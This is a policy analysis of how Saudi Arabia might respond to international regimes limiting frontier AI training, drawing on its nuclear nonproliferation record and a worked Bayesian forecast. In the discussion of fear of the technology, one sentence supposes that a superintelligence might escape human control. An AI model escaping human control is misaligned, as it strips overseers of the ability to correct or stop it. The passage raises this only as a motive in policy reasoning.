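Another kind of agreement would let some developers continue and compensate the rest for stopping. The gold standard worked in much the same way, since the UAE gave up enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States, which kept its own enrichment. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international project to develop the most advanced AI. All members would share the economic gains, but only a smaller group, chosen for expertise and representing many countries, would do the research. The paper predicts that other members would join for the benefits and the added safety even if they never saw the research.

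Other proposals concentrate on the benefits. The Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) would build or buy AI systems and distribute them to countries that commercial developers serve badly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews benefit-sharing as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier. It also describes a penalty for staying out, in which an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Losing Saudi Arabia's certification could hurt HUMAIN badly, because the company imports nearly all of its advanced hardware and wants to sell computing to foreign customers.

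Benefit-sharing may appeal less to Saudi Arabia than to a poorer country, because the kingdom can already buy access to good models. But it can't easily buy a guarantee that nobody will cut off that access. A treaty might offer that guarantee, a seat among the developers, or a contract to host the consortium's computing. The kingdom has land, energy and money to contribute, but much less expertise in training frontier models, which is what would count towards a place in MAGIC's research group.

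### Control through chip exports

The United States could also restrain other countries without a treaty, by deciding who gets its chips. This would not strictly be a restraint regime, because no other country would have to agree to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines three policies: keeping AI that could be used as a weapon away from rogue actors, using AI to strengthen one's own economy and armed forces, and deterrence. It argues that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres.

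Sabotage and American export controls could both affect Saudi Arabia, though it is not the sort of rogue actor they are meant to stop. A rival that wanted to stop an American frontier project might find a site in the kingdom easier to attack than one in Texas. Saudi infrastructure is within reach, as the Houthis showed in October 2026 when they attacked Riyadh's international airport and killed at least 13 people. And because HUMAIN needs American approval for its best chips, Washington could limit Saudi training by refusing licences or attaching conditions to them.

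So far the United States has used this power mainly to spread its technology. The Commerce Department justified its approval of chips for HUMAIN as promoting "continued American AI dominance". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that Washington must build more computing capacity with partners such as the Gulf states to stay ahead of China. A later administration that wanted restraint could use the same licences to limit the technology's spread. They would work best on future chips, since Washington can't easily recover those already delivered, and they would not remove open-weight models from Saudi servers.

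The table shows what each design would mean for the four activities. Several entries, especially those on hosting and investment, are inferences from the proposals.

| Design | Training in the kingdom | Using models | Hosting for others | Owning shares in foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for everyone | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | Existing models stay available | In monitored facilities, without large training runs | Allowed, but developers could not train larger models |
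| Cap on training | Banned above the cap | Allowed, including new models below the cap | Allowed with inspection | Allowed |
| Two-tier bargain | Only the consortium trains frontier models | Access to the consortium's systems | Possible if the consortium wanted Saudi sites | Less valuable, since private developers would lose the frontier |
| Chip-export control | Depends on licences and their conditions | Allowed; downloaded models stay available | Depends on licences and their conditions | Unaffected |

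### What Riyadh has already accepted

The firmest restrictions are the conditions on chip sales. On 19 November 2025, Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to HUMAIN and to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to keep checking compliance.

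If HUMAIN broke those requirements, it could lose its access to chips and perhaps face penalties under American law. The requirements bind the company and are not a treaty obligation of the Saudi state. Their content is hard to judge, because the Commerce Department was still discussing them with the companies when it announced the approvals, and in January 2026 the Middle East Institute was urging it to publish them. They may only guard against theft and resale, or they may also restrict who can use the chips and for what. A rule against smuggling would be a much weaker precedent for a restraint regime than a limit on training.

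The approval gives Washington lasting influence because it covers a small part of what HUMAIN wants. The company plans to install up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, some of them in the United States. The 35,000 approved in 2025 are about 6 percent of that, and HUMAIN will need further permission for most of the units it wants to bring to the kingdom. But even 35,000 units, if they were all in one cluster and used for nothing else, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's upper limit, in about six weeks.

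The governments' own agreement on AI is less clear. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The memorandum may be the same document as the partnership that Rubio and Prince Faisal signed. Kelley asked the White House for more details and was told that none were available. Governments usually choose a memorandum when they don't want to create legal obligations, so this one is probably a political commitment, though only the text could confirm that.

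"Foreign influence" presumably means China above all. In May 2025, while it was easing the Gulf states' access to American chips, the Trump administration took measures against Chinese-made ones, according to Fortune (2025). Those measures were American policy rather than a Saudi promise, and the public descriptions of the memorandum do not specify what Chinese equipment the kingdom must avoid. Whatever the hardware limits are, they did not prevent HUMAIN from releasing a model built on one of MiniMax's less than a year later. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the kingdom as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships.

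Saudi Arabia has also signed international declarations on the dangers of frontier AI. In November 2023 it joined the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In May 2024 it joined a ministerial statement in Seoul on managing such risks. Neither document is legally binding or limits what a country may train. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration and have since developed much more capable models.

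## Does the nuclear record predict conduct on AI?

Someone who expects Saudi Arabia to reject limits on frontier AI because it rejected limits on enrichment is making an argument like this:

1. For years Saudi Arabia refused to renounce a capability it did not have.
2. Outsiders know why it refused.
3. The same causes would act on frontier AI.
4. Saudi Arabia would therefore refuse a similar demand about frontier AI.

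Saudi Arabia's refusal to forgo enrichment is well documented, but its causes are much less certain, and only some of them would apply to AI. Most proposed regimes for AI restraint also differ from the demand that Riyadh rejected.

### Saudi resolve or American retreat

Saudi Arabia refused to accept a permanent ban on enrichment during three American presidencies. Nobody knows how it would have responded to a moratorium, or to a defence treaty offered in return for giving up enrichment and nothing else.

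The record may also reflect Washington's willingness to give way more than Riyadh's resolve. In July 2026 the United States signed without securing its main demand, and FDD called the result a "notable loosening of decades of U.S. nonproliferation practice". Riyadh had grounds to expect a concession, because Washington had accepted a non-binding statement from Vietnam and Congress had never written the gold standard into law. It may therefore have needed little resolve to keep refusing.

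However, the United States held its position for more than a decade and Saudi Arabia did not give in, even though it could not know that a more accommodating president would take office. Riyadh also eventually made concessions on inspections and American suppliers. Congressional sources called the outcome a compromise, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*.

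Either Saudi resolve or American willingness to yield could have produced the agreement, and its text doesn't show which did. A firm US demand that Saudi Arabia forgo frontier AI would fail if Saudi resolve decided the nuclear talks, but it might succeed if the outcome came from American willingness to yield, provided Washington stuck to the demand this time.

Washington used to prohibit large exports of AI chips to the Gulf, but it has lately been loosening that policy. Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* that on 23 November 2026 it announced approval of 300,000 chips for Qatar. On either explanation, Saudi Arabia would be unlikely to sign a selective ban soon if the ban depended on Washington alone.

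### Motives that might carry over

Saudi Arabia may have insisted on enrichment because it wanted equal status, a hedge against Iran, a fuel industry or a bargaining chip. The Iran war and the negotiations over Israel could have shown which motive mattered most, but neither did so clearly. Outsiders therefore can't claim to know why it insisted.

The argument would not need that claim if every plausible motive would also lead Riyadh to refuse limits on AI. The wish for equal status probably would, at least under rules that let American developers continue. A government that resented a promise Japan and Brazil had not made would have the same complaint about AI.

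The hedging motive applies less to AI, because Iran has no frontier model for the Saudis to match. The kingdom might want its own frontier models for military uses, but it can get many of the same benefits from models that others have trained.

Saudi Arabia has a stronger industrial motive for AI than it had for enrichment, because HUMAIN already has customers. Whether this would lead it to reject an agreement to forgo frontier AI depends on whether the agreement also restricted hosting, which is most of HUMAIN's business. If the government were bargaining, it would ask for a lot in return rather than refuse outright.

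### Scholars on the nuclear analogy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She defends the comparison, mainly because many of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. Researchers borrow the vocabulary of deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite the bold proposals of the 1940s so that people will consider bold proposals now.

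This defence does not help predict what Riyadh will do. For that, the government's incentives must be similar in the two cases, even if the technologies differ. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* is more relevant. It attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states mainly to governments that weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a bomb and decided against it, and suggests that nonproliferation may offer useful guidance for AI.

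AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons for rejecting the analogy between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses. No input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls treating AI as a class of weapons a "category error".

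The critics mostly ask whether nuclear-style controls would work on AI, not whether Saudi Arabia would accept them. Their points suggest reasons both to accept and to refuse. If AI is useful almost everywhere, giving it up would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up enrichment, but the proposed regimes would restrict the training of new models and leave existing ones in use. If AI's value rises gradually, a country could stay somewhat below the frontier and still get most of the benefit, which makes a limit easier to accept. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage.

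Fear of the technology itself could matter more than any of these differences. Saudi leaders had no reason to fear their own enrichment plant, but a government that thought superintelligence might escape human control would have reason to fear its own project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the countries signing such an agreement would regard the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. Hatz finds several authors who doubt that any such consensus exists. Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration, but this is weak evidence that it shares the fear. If it came to share it, its conduct over enrichment would be a poor guide to its conduct on AI.

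### Enrichment and frontier AI compared

The last column of this table is inference. It compares each driver's likely effect on a Saudi decision about AI with its effect on the decision about enrichment.

| Driver | Enrichment | Frontier AI | Refusal on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty right | Article IV of the NPT | No comparable clause | Less likely |
| A named rival | Iran | None so far, though neighbours compete for chips | Less likely, unless a neighbour could keep training |
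| Dependence on one supplier | Low: the kingdom had no American reactors to lose | High: HUMAIN's best chips need American approval | Less likely |
| Alternative suppliers | Several for reactors, none known for centrifuges | Chinese models now, perhaps competitive Chinese chips later | More likely |
| Prestige | Better terms than the UAE | A national company that the crown prince chairs | More likely |
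| Income | Uncertain exports, years away | Hosting contracts that start in 2027 | Less likely if hosting continues, more likely if it stops |
| Time to build | About a decade | Weeks for a large training run, once the chips are running | More likely for a permanent ban |
| Ease of inspection | Small plants are easy to hide | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to check | More likely |

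The drivers differ greatly in weight, so counting the rows would not settle the matter. Dependence on American chips will probably matter most in the next few years. Washington can hold up hardware for an AI business that is already operating, whereas in the nuclear talks it could withhold only reactors that the kingdom had never had. TelecomTV reports that HUMAIN buys from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, but all three are American, so spreading its orders among them gives it little protection from American export policy.

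HUMAIN's plans increase this dependence. It is aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Its October deal with Nvidia works out at about 320 chips per megawatt. At that ratio, 1.7 gigawatts would take roughly 550,000 chips, more than 15 times the number Washington approved for the company in 2025. Washington also sets the terms by itself. The Commerce Department finalised a new AI export rule in November 2026, according to Combs's *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (2026).

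Chinese suppliers could eventually weaken the American hold on chip supply. Chinese companies may in time match the firms that now dominate chipmaking, according to AI Frontiers. The law firm Steptoe writes in *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* that Riyadh would probably turn to China or other suppliers if the American nuclear agreement collapsed. The same could happen with chips, but a company that has built its data centres around American hardware can't switch quickly.

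HUMAIN's income gives Riyadh a reason to accept some limits on AI and resist others. EnterpriseAM writes that a programme of this size needs paying tenants to justify the expense. Nebius, an AI cloud company, has signed a preliminary framework for up to 50 megawatts at a site in Neom, half of the initial 100 megawatts under construction there. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that HUMAIN is also borrowing at home. HUMAIN could still collect rent under a ban on Saudi frontier models, but a ban on all large training runs would drive away some tenants and leave it with less income to repay its loans.

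The effect of building time depends on how long the promise lasts. Saudi Arabia would have given up almost nothing for ten years by promising not to enrich, whereas a promise not to train frontier models could affect the planned xAI site as soon as it opened. But the kingdom could resume training within months of a moratorium's end if it still had the chips, so a temporary ban might be easier to accept for AI than for enrichment.

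Inspection may be less of an obstacle than Riyadh's refusal of the Additional Protocol suggests. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the nuclear field has no equivalent to releasing a trained model. But she also cites Baker, who thinks inspectors could manage if they concentrated on hardware. They would then spend most of their time at large, declared data centres, and their checks would be similar to those Saudi Arabia accepted at covered sites in 2026. Riyadh would be more likely to resist letting inspectors search elsewhere in the country or look into its customers' work.

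The crown prince promised to match an Iranian bomb, but no Saudi leader is known to have made a similar promise about a particular country's AI. Rivalry could still grow. Qatar's state-owned AI company is due to receive about 100,000 of the chips approved in November, almost three times HUMAIN's 2025 allowance. A restraint regime that fixed each country's share at its current level would leave Saudi Arabia behind a much smaller neighbour, and Riyadh would probably object.

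### How Saudi Arabia came to join the NPT

Saudi Arabia made a binding promise to forgo nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT in 1988. It had previously said it would join when Israel did (Lippman 2008, *Nuclear Weapons and Saudi Strategy*), but Israel has never joined.

Under pressure from Israel, Washington refused to sell Saudi Arabia short-range Lance missiles and F-15E aircraft, FlightGlobal reports. The kingdom instead bought CSS-2 missiles from China for $3.5 billion. The missiles could reach Tehran and Tel Aviv but were too inaccurate to be much use with conventional explosives, and American officials had known the type only with nuclear warheads. Riyadh hid the purchase from Washington for more than two years, according to a Washington Post report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

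The United States confronted the Saudis on 6 March 1988. According to a Los Angeles Times report that month, a State Department spokesman said the Saudis had "assured us categorically" that they did not intend to acquire a nuclear capability. But Israel hinted that it might bomb the missiles. Within weeks, majorities in both chambers of Congress opposed a sale of equipment for Saudi surveillance aircraft, and the administration postponed another arms sale, worth $450 million.

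Secretary of State George Shultz flew to Riyadh to ask the kingdom to join the NPT. King Fahd assured President Reagan in writing that Saudi Arabia would not acquire nuclear or chemical warheads for the missiles. Prince Bandar bin Sultan, the Saudi ambassador in Washington, then negotiated a settlement in which the kingdom kept the missiles and joined the treaty. Responsible Statecraft (2020) writes that the Reagan administration "bludgeoned" the Saudis into it.

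Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988, when Washington applied heavy pressure and let the kingdom keep something it valued. The treaty had been in force since 1970, and its wide support had not persuaded Riyadh to join in those 18 years. The kingdom also gave up little by joining, since it had no known weapons programme to close. Its accession is therefore weak evidence that it accepts universal limits and rejects selective ones.

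The NPT is not fully universal either, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have locked in American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

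Saudi Arabia joined the NPT in 1988 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, the lower of the treaty's two tiers, which also included nearly every other country. It later refused the gold standard, which would have required it to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, a promise most of those countries had not made. Riyadh may therefore object less to a few countries having special privileges than to getting worse terms than its peers. This is an inference from two cases, but it would explain both decisions.

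Other treaties give it some support. Saudi Arabia ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Both treaties ban these weapons for every member, and Israel has ratified neither. Saudi Arabia has not ratified the treaty that bans nuclear tests, but neither have the United States and China.

All four treaties concern weapons or weapons tests, whereas enrichment and AI training also have peaceful uses. In 1988 Saudi Arabia renounced nuclear weapons but kept its legal freedom to enrich uranium. The equivalent for AI would be to renounce superintelligence while keeping the right to train large models. Saudi Arabia might well sign such an agreement, but it would do little to reassure countries worried about how quickly training large models could lead to superintelligence.

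The kingdom was also slow to let inspectors in. The NPT allows about 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but Saudi Arabia took until 2009. American pressure eased once the country had joined the treaty, and the missing agreement caused no comparable crisis. If an AI agreement let countries join first and arrange inspections later, pressure on them could ease in the same way and inspections could be delayed.

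A later missile purchase shows that Riyadh can accept technical limits on equipment it wants. In 2007 it reportedly bought newer Chinese missiles. The Washington Institute says these had been modified, reportedly at American insistence, to carry only non-nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues want a comparable measure for AI, with tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to show whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones.

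### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how far this history should change a forecast. One starts with a prior probability for each explanation and multiplies it by how likely each piece of evidence would be if that explanation were true. Dividing each result by their sum gives the updated, or posterior, probabilities. Every number here is invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose three explanations of Saudi conduct each have a prior probability of one third. Under "principle", the kingdom refuses to give up anything that other states may keep. Under "bargaining", it holds out until somebody offers enough in return. Under "rivals", it wants what its rivals have and gives up what they give up.

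| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the refusal to 2024 | Chance of the 2026 terms | Chance of accepting the chip conditions | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 32% |
| Price | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 48% |
| Rivals | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.037 | 20% |

The principle explanation best predicts Saudi Arabia's long refusal to give up enrichment. The rivals explanation does nearly as well, because Iran was enriching uranium throughout. The 2026 terms fit the price explanation, since Riyadh accepted conditions in return for American technology. They fit the rivals explanation poorly, since Iran had just lost much of its enrichment capacity. The price explanation also predicts that HUMAIN would accept conditions in exchange for chips. The principle explanation could allow this too, because the known conditions involve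 security and reporting rather than renunciation. Each probability assumes the evidence to its left, because these events were not independent.

The refusal alone raises the probability of the principle explanation from 33 to 41 percent, making it the most likely. Principle is still ahead of the price explanation, 44 percent to 37, once the 2026 terms are included. Adding the chip conditions makes price more likely than principle.

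Now suppose a regime asks Saudi Arabia for a permanent promise not to train frontier models, lets American developers continue, and offers a fair package of benefits. Say that the kingdom would refuse with a probability of 0.95 under principle, 0.4 under price and 0.5 under rivals. The overall chance of refusal is

0.32 × 0.95 + 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.5 = about 60 percent.

The forecast would have been 62 percent with the priors alone. The evidence changed which explanation was most likely but hardly changed the forecast, because the refusal raised it and the chip conditions lowered it again.

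Other assumptions move the result further:

| Change to the example | Principle | Price | Rivals | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 48% | 20% | 60% |
| Prior of 0.6 for principle, 0.2 for each of the others | 59% | 29% | 12% | 73% |
| Prior of 0.6 for price, 0.2 for each of the others | 16% | 74% | 10% | 50% |
| Chip conditions left out | 44% | 37% | 20% | 66% |
| Riyadh expected Washington to yield, so price predicts the refusal at 0.9 | 23% | 62% | 14% | 54% |
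| The reported ten-year wait is real, so principle predicts the 2026 terms at only 0.2 | 19% | 57% | 24% | 53% |
| The 1988 accession added, at 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 | 23% | 70% | 7% | 53% |
| A generous offer, which price refuses at 0.1 | 32% | 48% | 20% | 45% |
| A poor offer, which price refuses at 0.7 | 32% | 48% | 20% | 74% |

The forecast ranges from 45 to 74 percent depending only on the quality of the offer, but the nuclear record provides almost no evidence of what Riyadh would accept in return for forgoing frontier AI. It might ask for something Washington could not deliver, as it did over recognition of Israel.

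The forecast would also change if a halt applied equally to the United States, China and the other Gulf states. Suppose the chance of Saudi Arabia refusing such a halt were 0.2 under the principle hypothesis, 0.3 under price and 0.1 under rivals. With the original posteriors, the overall chance of refusal falls to about 23 percent. The drop comes entirely from those three assumptions, which rest mostly on the record with the NPT and the two weapons conventions.

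### Predicted responses to each regime

The nuclear record is most useful for predicting how Riyadh would respond to a two-tier bargain on AI, because the nuclear gold standard was also a two-tier bargain. It predicts that Riyadh would refuse a permanent ban and keep negotiating. A moratorium, a promise that the UAE would get no better terms, or a place in the consortium could change Riyadh's answer, but nobody knows which of these would be enough.

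Saudi Arabia's 1988 accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide than the enrichment dispute to how it would respond to a universal halt on frontier AI. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries, even reluctant ones. Saudi Arabia would find it hard to stay out of such a coalition because it depends on American chips and also works with Chinese developers. It would have less reason to comply if it doubted that both the United States and China were keeping their word. The National Institute for Public Policy predicts that China would not obey such rules and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

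A cap on training should be easier for Riyadh to accept, because it would require less of HUMAIN. HUMAIN has agreed to conditions on chip exports before, but the missile purchase of the 1980s suggests that a flat American refusal could lead the kingdom to turn to China, perhaps in secret.

All the predictions below are inferences, and the confidence levels are judgements rather than calculated probabilities.

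| Regime design | Predicted Saudi response | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt for everyone | Joins after the United States, China and most of its neighbours; bargains over hosting and a council seat; delays inspections | Accession to the NPT under pressure; the biological and chemical weapons conventions; the 21-year wait for a safeguards agreement | Low to moderate |
| Cap on training | Accepts if the cap applies to its neighbours too; tries to confine inspectors to declared data centres | HUMAIN trains little at the frontier; Riyadh accepted inspections at covered sites in 2026 | Moderate |
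| Two-tier bargain | Refuses a permanent ban; negotiates over a moratorium, guaranteed access or a place among the developers | Refusal of the gold standard; the 2026 nuclear terms | Moderate on the refusal, low on whether an acceptable price exists |
| Chip-export control | Complies while the chips keep coming; looks to China if Washington cuts supplies | The 2025 chip conditions; HUMAIN's work with MiniMax; the purchase of Chinese missiles after an American refusal | Moderate to high for the next few years, low after that |
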